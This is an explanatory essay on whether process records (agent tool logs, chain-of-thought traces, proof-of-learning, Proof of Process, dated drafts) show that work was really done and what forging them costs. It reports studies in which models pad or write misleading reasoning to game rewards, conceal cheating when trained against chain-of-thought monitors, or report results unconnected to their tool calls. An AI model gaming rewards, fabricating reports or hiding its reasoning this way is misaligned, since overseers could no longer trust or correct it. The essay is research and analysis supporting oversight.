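An agent can make a real call, report it accurately and ignore the result. For example, it might decide that the fault is in the password check, run the tests, and write the diagnosis it would have written without them. The log is genuine and the agent's account matches it, but the call did not contribute to the answer. An agent can also easily fill a log with quick, real calls, such as listing the files in a folder.

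Gurram's program partly addresses this problem by requiring every value in the answer to match a correct tool result, something in the user's question, or the result of a simple calculation from these. But a match doesn't prove the value came from the tool, because the model may have produced it from its training.

A more direct test is to change the tool result and see whether the answer changes. In another experiment, Gurram altered one detail of an agent's first tool call after the model had written it, for example replacing London with Manchester, and compared the run with an unaltered run of the same task. In 157 pairs, the agent succeeded in the unaltered run but never made the correct call in the altered one. In 135 of these, the answer contained something that the correct result would have ruled out or lacked something it would have supplied, which suggests that the altered call usually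 affected the answer. In the other 22, the answer passed the check without the correct call, either because both calls would have returned the same values or because the model didn't need the result.

The experiment also shows that it matters where a log gets its information. In 152 of the 157 pairs, the model requested the right thing but the harness executed something else. A log of the executed calls would have revealed the change, but a log of the model's requests would have looked correct.

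A company could try something similar on a finished run. Vispute and Kadam's design can give a model the recorded tool results again and let it redo its reasoning, which they propose as a way to compare model versions. If the company replaced a recorded "all tests passed" with "three tests failed" and the model still reported success, the test output probably had little influence on its report. The company would need to repeat the replay, because a model's answers vary from run to run.

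## When an agent needs its written reasoning to solve the task

Inventing a test run costs an agent about a cent, because a false report only has to sound right. Reasoning can be harder to fake. Suppose a model has to work out ((17 × 4 + 9) × 3 − 6) ÷ 5 and succeeds only if it writes down each intermediate result: 68, 77, 231 and 225. It can't generate these steps backward from the answer, because it needs to write them to get to 45. It could add a false derivation afterwards, but that would take more tokens than leaving the real one.

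The case for trusting a self-written trace is strongest when the agent needs the written steps to solve the task, because faking the steps and still giving the right answer takes at least as much effort as doing the work. This applies to the chain of thought but not to the final report, which the model writes after it has the answer. The reader also has to know that the answer is right, since a plausible derivation of a wrong answer takes no more effort to write than any other text. And the model must have had no other source for the answer, such as a hint or a memorized solution.

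### Why some problems require writing

A language model produces text one token at a time, running its input through a fixed stack of layers for each token. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, explain why long calculations have to pass through the text. Information moves only upward through the stack, so the model has to write a token before the first layers can use what the last layers computed. A single layer can process many parts of a problem at once, but when every step needs the previous step's result, the number of layers limits how many steps the model can complete without writing.

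Brown-Cohen and his co-authors, who work at Google DeepMind, define a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without readable intermediate steps. They count each simple operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, as one step. For the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculated an upper bound of

4,370 + 8 × log₂ *T*

where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the text adds only eight steps, and the bound is 4,490 at the model's maximum length. For the largest Gemma 3 model, it is 11,662. These figures limit what the architecture allows, and a model may have learned to use only a small part of it. A calculation with seven operations needs nothing like 4,000 steps in sequence, yet many models get such calculations wrong when they have to answer immediately.

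### Computation and justification

Written reasoning is necessary if the model could not have reached its answer without it, and optional otherwise. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) credits this distinction to a 2025 paper by Emmons and colleagues. According to that paper, models in earlier experiments left hints out of their written reasoning because they didn't need the reasoning; they had already settled on an answer internally, and the text only justified it.

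A derivation takes a model about as many tokens to write out whether the model relied on it or wrote it for show. So when the reasoning is optional, its length is no evidence that it produced the answer. Optional reasoning isn't always for show, though. A model may use it to check an answer it already has, and the check is real even if nothing changes.

### Removing, shortening and altering the reasoning

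The simplest way to test whether a model needs its written reasoning is to make it answer without any. Researchers usually supply the opening words of the answer, such as "The final answer is:", and measure the probability that the model gives to each possible continuation. Bürger and colleagues count the reasoning as necessary if the model gives the answer in question a probability below 1 percent.

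A finer test cuts the reasoning off partway and makes the model answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Theater* with two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. They also trained a probe, a small program that predicts a model's final answer from its internal activity, and asked another language model whether the text so far indicated an answer. On a test mostly of factual recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the text indicated the answer. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually.

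Boppana and colleagues quantified the mismatch by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy rose with how fast the text reader's did. A value near zero means the two rose at about the same rate.

| Model | Factual recall | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Almost all of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on the science questions looks like real work, but some of GPT-OSS's seems to have been for show even there. Stopping the models once the probe's confidence was high cut token use by up to 80 percent on the recall questions and 30 percent on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

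Researchers can also let the model continue from the cut instead of forcing it to answer. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) did this with problems that have many correct solutions, cutting each trace at nine points and sampling 16 continuations from each point. The models' commitment to one solution grew over much of the reasoning and jumped when they first tried out a value. We would expect this pattern if the models were using the text to search for a solution, although the paper does not claim to show how they compute their answers.

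*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested the written reasoning of 16 models one step at a time. For OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason, 74 to 88 percent of steps were necessary on five of six tasks, and a single step almost never gave the answer. Most general-purpose models wrote steps that made no difference to their answers. The tasks included judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, which most models can presumably do without writing anything, so these results are weak evidence about harder work. A step can also look unnecessary because a later one repeats it.

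Deleting a model's reasoning can make that reasoning look more important than it is. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) trained the model Qwen3-235B to answer two questions in one response. When they deleted its reasoning about the first question, its accuracy on the second fell from 96.5 to 94.4 percent, as if the second answer had partly depended on that reasoning. But putting a single random token in the gap restored the accuracy completely, so the drop came from the gap rather than the lost content. A careful test therefore both deletes the reasoning and, separately, replaces it with unrelated text.

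Someone who buys access to a commercial model often can't run all of these tests. Baherwani and colleagues note that the interfaces for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 don't let users supply the start of an answer. A company could still switch off the reasoning and ask a hundred times for the diagnosis of its login fault. If the model named the right line of code in most attempts, it didn't need the page of written diagnosis to find the fault.

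### METR's test with clues that take work to read

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) is the strongest evidence that necessary reasoning can be trusted. The researchers began with the hint experiments and noticed that every model they tested could understand the original hints, such as one that gave the answer as "A", without writing anything about them. So they made hints that take some working out. One was a note that gave the expected answer as the number of characters in a Latin sentence plus 4,002.

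The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B on competition-style mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers, which makes guessing impractical. For each model, they kept only the problems it failed in all ten attempts, so if it then solved one with a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue. They wrote 131 clues and measured how often each model could work them out without any written reasoning.

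Among 21,272 runs in which the clue was too hard for the model to use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue, and even those may have been mislabeled. A model passed if it worked through the clue's arithmetic in full, even if it gave a false account of where the numbers came from. Models did not reliably meet the stricter standard of admitting that they had used a clue, even when the clue was hard. The traces therefore showed the work much more reliably than its source. Dhoot found a similar pattern in 11 models from six families, which rarely followed a hint without mentioning it when using the hint required computation.

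METR also tested whether a reader could tell a copied answer from a solved one. It gave another model, OpenAI's o3, each problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. o3 flagged 99.3 percent of the runs that had used a clue and 3.8 percent of the honest ones. It was therefore about 140 times as likely to clear an honest run as one that had used a clue, a ratio that few other process records match.

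That ratio probably wouldn't hold in ordinary use. The runs with clues and the honest runs had different prompts. METR also had to push the models to use the clues, because they otherwise ignored many of them more than 85 percent of the time, and this left oddities in the text that made detection easier. On the other hand, expert prompters spent 119 hours trying to make the models hide what they were doing, and succeeded only on easy clues. In one attempt, they told the model to write like a caveman who feels answers in the trees and stars, and it still wrote out its calculations. Training might teach a model to hide its steps better than a prompt can, but METR didn't test that.

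### What models can solve without writing

Baherwani and colleagues measured how often 13 models gave the right answer with their reasoning switched off. One task was arithmetic with five to seven nested operations, like the example that opened this section, and another was multiplying two four-digit numbers. They then repeated the test with the numbers from 1 to 100 placed before the answer. The table shows the results for six of the models.

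| Model | Arithmetic, answer only | Arithmetic, after the numbers 1 to 100 | Multiplication, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

Baherwani and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a ranking, because they couldn't control how each provider ran its model and had to test GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 in a slightly different way. The differences are still large enough to matter. If Qwen3-235B correctly solves one of the arithmetic problems and shows its working, it probably needed the working. GPT-5.5 doesn't need to write out its working for the same problem, so it could have written it to fit an answer it already had.

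The middle column further complicates the test of necessity, because the numbers from 1 to 100 contain no information about the problem, yet they raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy by 30 percentage points. Extra tokens seem to let some models do more computation, although Baherwani and colleagues found cases where something else must explain part of the gain. So a model can benefit from writing text whose meaning is unrelated to how it reached the answer. Baherwani and colleagues describe the gains as small compared with those from ordinary written reasoning, which limits how much work a model could currently hide this way.

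### A boundary that moves

A newer model may not need a reasoning trace that last year's model needed, even if the words are identical. Model size seems to be part of the reason. When Boppana and colleagues compared models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters on the recall questions, the probe generally predicted the final answer more accurately at the start of the reasoning in larger models. A university or company that tests whether a model needs its reasoning would have to repeat the test after every upgrade.

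The limit set by architecture has moved more slowly. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a related measure and find that it has grown slowly in open-weight models. They want developers to track and report it for their own models, alongside direct measurements of how well the reasoning can be monitored.

A change of design could abruptly raise the limit on unwritten computation. A looped Transformer runs its input through the same layers several times before writing a token, so 60 layers used four times allow as long a chain of computation as 240 layers used once. Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyze designs that go further and carry a hidden state from each token to the next. The longest unwritten computation then grows in proportion to the length of the text, instead of by a few steps each time the text doubles.

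Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety researchers' alarm at reports that OpenAI used looped Transformers in GPT-6 Astra. Several worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until no readable steps remained. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

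If a reader makes deception harder, a model is slightly more likely to need written reasoning for it. METR suggests questioning two copies of a model separately. One copy may be able to invent a story without written reasoning, but both copies would have to arrive at the same story, which is more likely to require it.

### What a trace costs a trained model

Costs affect a model mainly through training, so "cheap" has to mean something different for a model than for a student. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt many tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Training can strengthen only behavior that the model already produces sometimes. Behavior is therefore cheap for a model if the model happens on it early in training and it reliably earns a high score.

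If a problem requires written steps and the score depends only on whether the answer is right, training favors steps that lead to the right answer. If a grader also reads the reasoning and gives higher marks when it looks careful, the model can earn marks by making its reasoning look careful, which is usually easier to learn than a better way of solving the problem.

Baherwani and colleagues saw this happen when they tried to get Qwen3-235B to hide its reasoning about a second question inside its reasoning about a first. One reward was

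1 if the second answer is correct (otherwise 0) − *r*₂/(*r*₁ + *r*₂)

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the lengths of the two pieces of reasoning. With 200 tokens for each, the penalty is 0.5. The researchers hoped that the model would shrink *r*₂ by moving the real work into *r*₁. Once they added a monitor, the model padded *r*₁ instead. With 3,800 tokens of padding-filled reasoning about the first question, the penalty on an unchanged *r*₂ falls to 0.05. Deleting *r*₁ did no harm to the second answer, so the extra text had earned a reward without doing any work.

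Another of their rewards favored reasoning that would mislead a weaker model. Qwen3-235B learned to state the correct answer early, write a word such as "wait", and argue its way to a wrong conclusion, but still give the correct answer at the end. Anyone who took that trace for a derivation of the answer would have misunderstood how the model used it.

Penalizing bad reasoning can also hide it. Baherwani and colleagues summarize a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which training a model against a monitor of its chain of thought led it to conceal its cheating. METR points to the same risk but leaves open whether it extends to complex behavior that requires written reasoning. There is some reason for optimism because a model that needs its written steps can't drop them and still solve the task, though it might learn to write them in a form that people can't follow.

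Keeping graders away from the reasoning removes the direct reward for how it looks, but doesn't guarantee that it stays readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that models first learn to write by imitating human text, while reasoning training rewards whatever text helps them solve problems. They think the imitation still has more influence, but that much more reasoning training could change this.

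OpenAI has broken this rule by mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that automated graders had seen the chain of thought in some of the training of its recent models. OpenAI calls this an accident, which implies that it normally means to keep the chain of thought hidden from graders. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, including its evidence about whether the mistake had made the models harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's, because Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

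### Influences that a necessary trace leaves out

Even if a model needed every step it wrote, something else may have affected which steps it took. Bürger and colleagues tested this with medical cases that a small model, Qwen3-8B, could not diagnose without written reasoning. They removed one fact from a case, such as the patient's sex, and compared how often the model reached the correct diagnosis with and without it. If *p* is the success rate with the fact and *q* the rate without it, the fact must have influenced at least this share of the correct answers:

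(*p* − *q*)/*p*

As an invented example, if the model is right 50 percent of the time when given the patient's sex and 40 percent when not, the sex mattered in at least a fifth of the correct diagnoses. On a set of thyroid cases, the actual minimum was 19 percent for the patient's sex and 24 percent for an entry labeled "query on thyroxine". The written reasoning almost never used either fact. Many traces repeat all the patient's details at the beginning, but that didn't count as using them.

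The model may have worked through the laboratory values in writing and taken the patient's sex into account silently at the end. To check, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning written without the fact and added the fact only after the model had settled on its answer. This produced 7 percent of the full effect for sex and 14 percent for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore seems to have come through the written steps, perhaps by shifting small choices in them. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes the same mechanism, in which unreported information nudges choices within reasoning that remains plausible. It argues that such nudges could cause some harmful behavior but could not support complex scheming.

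These results are more compatible with METR's than they seem. METR's models had to decode a clue before they could use it, and the decoding appeared in the text, whereas a model can use a patient's sex without decoding anything. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to reveal an influence when the model has to spend many steps on that particular influence, but they haven't tested this. The largest model they studied also has only 31 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-R1.

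Some researchers object to calling such reasoning unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's internal computation can't be translated cleanly into a sequence of steps, so a trace can omit an influence without misreporting the reasoning. That is a fair defense of the traces as accounts of how the model worked. It doesn't help a doctor who wants to know whether the patient's sex affected a diagnosis. She could rerun the case many times without that detail to learn how much it matters on average, but as Bürger and colleagues acknowledge, this can't show whether it influenced that particular diagnosis.

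## Schemes designed to make forgery cost more than the work

When a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, faking the steps saves it nothing. That protection comes from how language models compute, not from anyone's design. Researchers have also tried to build such protection into records, with one scheme for the training of AI models and another for writing. Both schemes explicitly aim to make forging a record take more resources than doing the work, so their results test the central claim quite directly.

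### Proof-of-learning

A neural network's behavior depends on its weights, a long list of numbers. To train the network, a computer takes a batch of examples and calculates the gradient, which shows how changing each weight would change the network's error. It then shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats these steps many thousands of times. The result is a file that a thief can copy in minutes, so a company whose model turns up in a competitor's product may want to prove that it did the training. A company that pays outsiders for part of its training may also want proof that they did the computing.

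Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a record for both purposes.

1. The trainer starts from random weights. During training, it saves the weights at regular intervals and notes which examples it used at each step, with a fingerprint of those examples.
2. It signs the record and encrypts it so that only the verifier can read it.
3. The verifier tests whether the starting weights look random.
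4. The verifier picks some of the intervals, loads the weights saved at the start of each one, repeats the training steps with the same examples, and compares the result with the next saved weights.

Without the test of the starting weights, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a very lucky random start. The record of those steps would be genuine, as are the keystrokes of a student copying an essay.

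Jia and colleagues set two requirements, which fit on one line:

average cost of checking ≤ average cost of training ≤ average cost of forging

The right-hand half restates the central claim as a design goal. As discussed earlier, this leaves out the stake. Suppose a model costs $5 million to train, the record costs $6 million to forge, and winning the dispute over the model's ownership is worth $50 million. The record meets the requirement, but a thief would still gain by forging it.

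The left-hand half is harder to meet than it looks. In one of the paper's tests, training took 200 passes through the data at 390 steps each, or 78,000 steps. The recommended setting was to save the weights once per pass. A verifier who checks one interval per pass must then repeat all 78,000 training steps, although the verifier can run the intervals in parallel because each starts from saved weights. If the trainer saves the weights every 100 steps instead, checking one interval per pass takes 20,000 steps, about a quarter of the original work.

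Honest trainers often save intermediate weights anyway, in case a computer fails, so the record adds little computing. Storage is the larger burden, since saving every 100 steps in that test leaves 780 copies of the model. That is manageable for a small image classifier, but 780 copies of a model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, would fill about 156 terabytes.

### Why forging turned out to be cheaper

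A thief who has only a model's finished weights might try to forge its training history by working out which weights came just before them, then which came before those, and so on back to a random start. Jia and colleagues made a good case that this takes at least as much computing as training. Working backward from the finished product therefore seems harder for model training than for an essay, where it is easy.

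But a forger only needs a record that passes the check, and she doesn't have to reconstruct a real training run to make one. The requirement covers every possible way of making such a record. Jia and colleagues examined several ways and had no proof about the rest.

Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, found ways to forge a proof with less computation. The same training steps give slightly different weights on different hardware, so the verifier has to accept small differences, and a forgery can pass if it stays within that tolerance. The scheme's assumptions also let a forger alter the training data, and the changes to the images were too small to see.

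Each step in a forged record took about 31 gradient calculations, compared with one for an honest step, but the forged record could be much shorter. About 2,516 forged steps take as many calculations as 78,000 honest ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, forged records of little more than 1,000 steps passed. Measured running times favored the forger even more.

| Images | Forging method | Shortest record that passed | Length at which forging took as long as training | Cheapest forgery, as a share of training time |
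|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Basic | 1,000 steps | 4,000 steps | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | Optimized | 1,000 | 6,000 | 17% |
| CIFAR-100 | Basic | 1,300 | 1,700 | 76% |
| CIFAR-100 | Optimized | 1,500 | 4,000 | 38% |
| Ten classes from ImageNet | Basic | 500 | 3,000 | 17% |
| Ten classes from ImageNet | Optimized | 500 | 18,000 | 3% |

The last column is an estimate that assumes time grows in proportion to the record's length. Honest training on CIFAR-10 took about 77 minutes (4,607 seconds), so the fastest forgery would take roughly 13 minutes. Forging on the weakest of four graphics cards also took less time than training on the strongest.

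Zhang and colleagues describe a dispute in which the verifier has never seen the original data, and so wouldn't notice that someone had altered it. Two hospitals share patient data, one trains a model, and the other claims the model as its own. The verifier could still compare the two hospitals' files and look for small alterations. To rule out that comparison, the researchers split a dataset in half, trained on one half and forged with the other, and the forgeries still passed.

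### What a proof of security would need

The seven researchers who designed proof-of-learning replied the following year, together with a new lead author (Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*). They agreed that a forger could beat the scheme but thought that Zhang's team had made forgery too easy by choosing the saving interval and the tolerance themselves, when the verifier should set both. On CIFAR-100, those settings let the recomputed weights differ by 10 percent after 100 steps. When Fang and colleagues cut both settings tenfold, they couldn't get the forgery to work.

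This might have rescued the scheme, but they also found new attacks that worked in many settings and used a fraction of the resources earlier attacks needed. They then asked what someone would need to know to prove that forging always takes a lot of resources.

The verifier would need a tolerance strict enough to reject forgeries but loose enough to allow for hardware noise in honest work. Fang and colleagues proved that whatever share of honest steps the verifier wants to accept, there is a smallest tolerance that accepts it. Nobody knows how to calculate that tolerance, because the noise depends on the hardware, software and stage of training.

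A forger can also exploit a verifier that checks only part of the record. The original scheme checks the largest changes in the weights, on the theory that a forgery contains sudden jumps. A forger who knows this rule can put valid steps where the verifier will look and invalid ones elsewhere. No one yet knows how to check less than the whole record and still always catch an error anywhere in it.

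The forger has the finished weights, which the honest trainer didn't have at the start. A proof would have to show that knowing the final weights gives no shortcut to constructing a believable training history. Fang and colleagues traced this problem to open questions in learning theory, though they knew of no practical attack that used such a shortcut.

They did find a partial repair. Let *g* be the recorded change in the weights over a step and *g*′ the change the verifier gets when repeating it. Instead of a fixed tolerance, the verifier accepts the step only if

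‖*g* − *g*′‖ < min(‖*g*‖, ‖*g*′‖)

where ‖ ‖ means the size of a change. The difference must be smaller than either change, which forces the two to point within 60 degrees of each other. A forger can then no longer hide a wrong step by making it tiny, because the tolerance shrinks with it. In their tests, this rule stopped every attack known at the time, including their own. That is good evidence against those attacks, but the original scheme had also survived every attack its designers tried.

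Zhang and colleagues suggested a more thorough fix, in which the trainer produces a mathematical proof that it ran each calculation correctly. They expected this to require an overwhelming amount of extra computing, which the honest trainer would have to do. Fang and colleagues thought it more promising to have trainers commit to information early, particularly to their dataset, before there are finished weights for a forger to work back from. A trainer can do this with little computing by publishing a fingerprint of the data.

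If forging a training record really did take more work than training, the record would be stronger evidence than any version history. A trainer produces the weights by doing the calculations, so proof that the calculations took place would also be good evidence of where the weights came from. Version histories are weaker partly because nobody can rerun a student's thinking from one saved draft and check that it leads to the next.

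### How Proof of Process slows down a forger

Condrey designed Proof of Process to make writing records hard to forge without rerunning anything. His software takes a checkpoint at regular intervals, every 30 seconds by default in the March 2026 version. Each checkpoint contains a fingerprint of the document, the numbers of characters added and deleted, a summary of the typing rhythm, and the fingerprint of the previous checkpoint. As with a hash-chained agent log, the chain alone wouldn't slow down a writer who holds the only copy, because she could recompute all of it almost instantly.

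The delay comes from a verifiable delay function, a calculation that nobody can speed up by using more computers. The simplest kind applies a hash function to its own output again and again:

output = H(H(H(… H(input) …)))

Each round of the delay computation uses the result of the round before it, so a thousand computers can't finish it any faster than one. At ten million rounds a second, a delay of 8.3 hours takes about 300 billion rounds. The input for each checkpoint includes the previous checkpoint's output and the current document's fingerprint. A forger therefore can't start a delay until she has settled on the draft it covers, and she can't run the delays for Monday's and Tuesday's drafts at the same time.

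The verifier doesn't face this restriction. The record contains the input and output of every delay, so the verifier can divide the checking among many processors, or check only a random sample. Random sampling works better here than checking the largest updates did in proof-of-learning. To save half the time, a forger would have to fake half the delays, and ten random checks would miss all the fakes only about once in 1,000 attempts.

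The verifier can tell how much time passed from the number of rounds only if it knows how fast the writer's computer is. Condrey has the software measure this speed and, where possible, a security chip sign the measurement. Without the chip, the writer's own software reports the speed, and the draft treats anything from one million to 100 million rounds a second as plausible for a desktop or laptop. A forger whose computer runs at the top of that range could report the bottom and make five minutes of computation look like 8.3 hours.

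A cautious verifier could assume that every writer has the fastest machine. Then an honest student whose laptop runs ten million rounds a second would get credit for 50 minutes instead of 8.3 hours. The March version relies mainly on a memory-intensive function. This reduces the advantage of specialized hardware, but the verifier still needs to know the machine's speed.

### What 8.3 hours costs

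Condrey illustrates a security claim with a record that would take at least 8.3 hours of computing and an estimated $42 to $126 to forge, but his formulas give different figures. Renting a machine for those 8.3 hours at $0.085 an hour costs about $0.71, before electricity. He then adds the forger's time at $50 an hour, with a low estimate of a fifth of that and a high estimate of four times that.

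| Forging an 8.3-hour record | Machine | Forger's time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft's formula, central estimate | $0.71 | $415 | $416 |
| Draft's formula, low estimate | $0.35 | $83 | $83 |
| Draft's formula, high estimate | $1.06 | $1,660 | $1,661 |
| Machine runs unattended after ten minutes of setup | $0.71 | $8.33 | $9 |

The forger's time makes up more than 99 percent of the central estimate, but she can spend most of that time on other things while the machine runs. The last row leaves out the work of inventing believable drafts and typing rhythms, which may well cost more than everything the row includes.

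These differences can change whether a reader accepts a record. Condrey's rules require the low estimate, and at $83 his sample record would fall below the $100 minimum in his sample policy. A record would need about ten hours of delay to pass, or 49 days if we counted only machine rental.

The delay matters most when the forger is short of time. A student who learns on Monday that she must show her writing record on Friday has about 96 hours, more than enough to compute an 8.3-hour record. Condrey also describes a dissertation in progress whose record spans 90 days but contains only about 3.5 hours of delay. A forger could recompute that in an afternoon for about 30 cents of machine time. To fill all 90 days with delay, the honest writer's computer would have to run day and night.

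The delays also don't show which days the writing happened on, and the writer's own clock can't prove it. The draft therefore has an optional section for timestamps from outside services. Timestamps made during the 90 days would defeat the afternoon forgery.

### Copying while the clock runs

A student can copy a generated essay without faking any date or delay in the record. She turns on the software, types for 20 minutes in short bursts over an evening, and lets the delay function run in the background. At Condrey's rate of $50 an hour, the typing costs her about $17.

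In the March draft, Condrey calls this the "canonical forgery attack" and concedes that it remains "economically viable for short documents". His defenses are typing rhythm and the pattern of corrections, which are weak evidence against a careful copier. He also points out that longer documents take longer to retype, but they also take longer to write. An 80,000-word thesis would take about 27 hours to retype at 50 words a minute, and 800 hours to write at the pace of the earlier essay example. For both the essay and the thesis, retyping takes about a thirtieth as long as writing.

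Condrey's claim that a record meeting a cost threshold is "proven expensive to forge" is therefore too broad for a record of live copying. The scheme can make it slow to invent past sessions if the verifier knows the computer's speed, but it makes it barely harder to type somebody else's text in a real session.

The scheme's privacy protections also limit what a verifier can check, because the verifier sees fingerprints and character counts but never the drafts. Condrey lists "no checkpoint added more than 500 characters" among the claims that a verifier can prove from the record alone. The verifier can check the arithmetic, but software on the writer's computer supplied the counts, and a fingerprint doesn't reveal the length of the text behind it. To confirm the counts, the verifier would have to match each draft to its fingerprint, which would require the writer to keep the drafts and show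 them.

An honest writer has to use the software every time she works on the document, let it use part of her processor's capacity, and hand over data about her typing, which the March draft classifies as biometric. If she writes on paper and types up the result, the record covers only the typing. Condrey intends the scheme to be voluntary but lets universities and publishers decide whether to require it.

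The proposal is still an individual submission from a vendor. Internet-Drafts are valid for at most six months. The February version expired on 10 August 2026 and the March version on 26 September, so the proposal has lapsed unless Condrey has filed a newer version.

### Dated drafts held by someone else

A student can get much of the benefit of a delay function by emailing each draft to her tutor. The tutor's mail server then holds a dated copy that the student can't change. This works as long as the tutor keeps the message and the panel trusts the server.

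*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, 1991) describes a way to date a draft without showing it to anyone. The writer sends only the draft's fingerprint to a timestamping service, which returns a signed, dated certificate. Each certificate also includes information from earlier ones, which makes it hard for the service to backdate one. In a dispute, the writer produces the draft, and anyone can check that its fingerprint matches the certificate.

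The certificate proves only that the draft existed by that date, not who wrote it or whether they wrote it that day or a month earlier. A student can generate an essay on Monday, have a language model write three worse versions, and deposit one version each evening, from worst to best. This takes perhaps 15 minutes, so dated drafts fall far short of making forgery take more effort than the work.

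Dated deposits are still useful evidence because forging them requires planning ahead. A student who pastes in an essay an hour before the deadline can't get a certificate from the previous week, and neither can someone who first thinks of inventing drafts after an accusation. The deposits therefore keep the likelihood ratio up by reducing the number of people who can forge, even though forging takes little effort for those who still can.

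Deposits may be even more useful in a dispute over a trained model. If the trainer deposits a fingerprint of the finished weights before releasing them, a thief who copies the released model can only get a later date. Jia and colleagues suggest timestamping the proof or publishing it in a public ledger, to stop someone else from claiming to have published it first. An early date doesn't help a company check whether a contractor did the computing it paid for, and it could favor an employee who stole the weights before release and deposited them first.

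For an honest worker, each deposit takes seconds if software makes it automatically. But she has to keep an exact copy of every draft, because changing a single comma changes the fingerprint. She also has to start making deposits before she has any reason to think someone will doubt her.

### Questions asked afterwards

A teacher can also ask the student questions about her essay in person, without showing them to her beforehand. In the cryptographic exchange described earlier, the verifier was convinced because the prover couldn't know his coin tosses in advance. Questions about an essay are less reliable, since a student can guess some of them and an honest writer can forget some of the answers.

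Suppose, with invented figures, that a teacher asks five questions and expects at least four good answers. An honest writer answers each question well 90 percent of the time, and a student who has only skimmed her generated essay does so 50 percent of the time. If the answers are independent, the honest writer passes 92 percent of the time and the other student 19 percent, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 4.9. If the other student studies the essay for two hours and can then answer each question well 80 percent of the time, she passes 74 percent of the time, and the ratio drops to about 1.2.

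Two hours of study is still far less than ten hours of writing, so asking questions doesn't make forgery take more time than the work either. A teacher may be satisfied that a cheat had to learn the material, but a prize jury or a publisher cares who wrote the text.

The examiner bears most of the burden. At 15 minutes each, questioning 1,000 students takes 250 hours. Questioning a quarter of them at random takes about 63 hours and gives a student who has only skimmed her essay a 20 percent chance of failing. The student with an auto-typer in the earlier example would write her own essay if her chance of exposure were above about 17 percent, so random questioning would barely deter her, if failing counted as exposure. It wouldn't deter a classmate who was willing to study his essay, since his chance of failing would be under 7 percent.

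But failing shouldn't count as proof of cheating. If 80 percent of the class did their own work, about 200 of the 250 students questioned are honest, and 16 of those would fail. More would probably fail if they were questioned months after the deadline, or if they were anxious or working in a second language. The teacher can reduce these errors by asking about choices the student made and by treating poor performance as a reason to look further.

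Questions are less useful for testing AI agents. An agent that has copied a fix can read the code and explain it fluently for about a cent. A company would learn more about whether the agent can diagnose faults by giving it a new fault of the same kind, with no earlier repair to copy.

The table shows which of the four claims each method supports.

| Method | Claims it supports | Cheapest known way past it | Cost to an honest worker |
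|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Actions and origin, to the extent that forging is expensive | A short forged record, if the verifier uses the original fixed tolerance | Storing many copies of the model and showing the data to a verifier |
| Proof of Process | A minimum time, and the order of the checkpoints | Copying a finished text during a real session | Running the software throughout and sharing typing data |
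| Dated deposits | That a draft existed by a certain date | Preparing false drafts early and depositing them on schedule | A few seconds per draft, and starting before any dispute |
| Questions in person | Origin, indirectly, through understanding | Studying the copied work | About 15 minutes, and the risk of a bad day |

Dated deposits and questions work better together than separately, and neither needs special hardware. If a tutor raises an unexpected objection on Wednesday and the student deposits a revision that answers it on Thursday, the revision must have been written between the two. A language model could write it in a few seconds, so the tutor learns more by raising the objection face to face and listening to the student's first reply.
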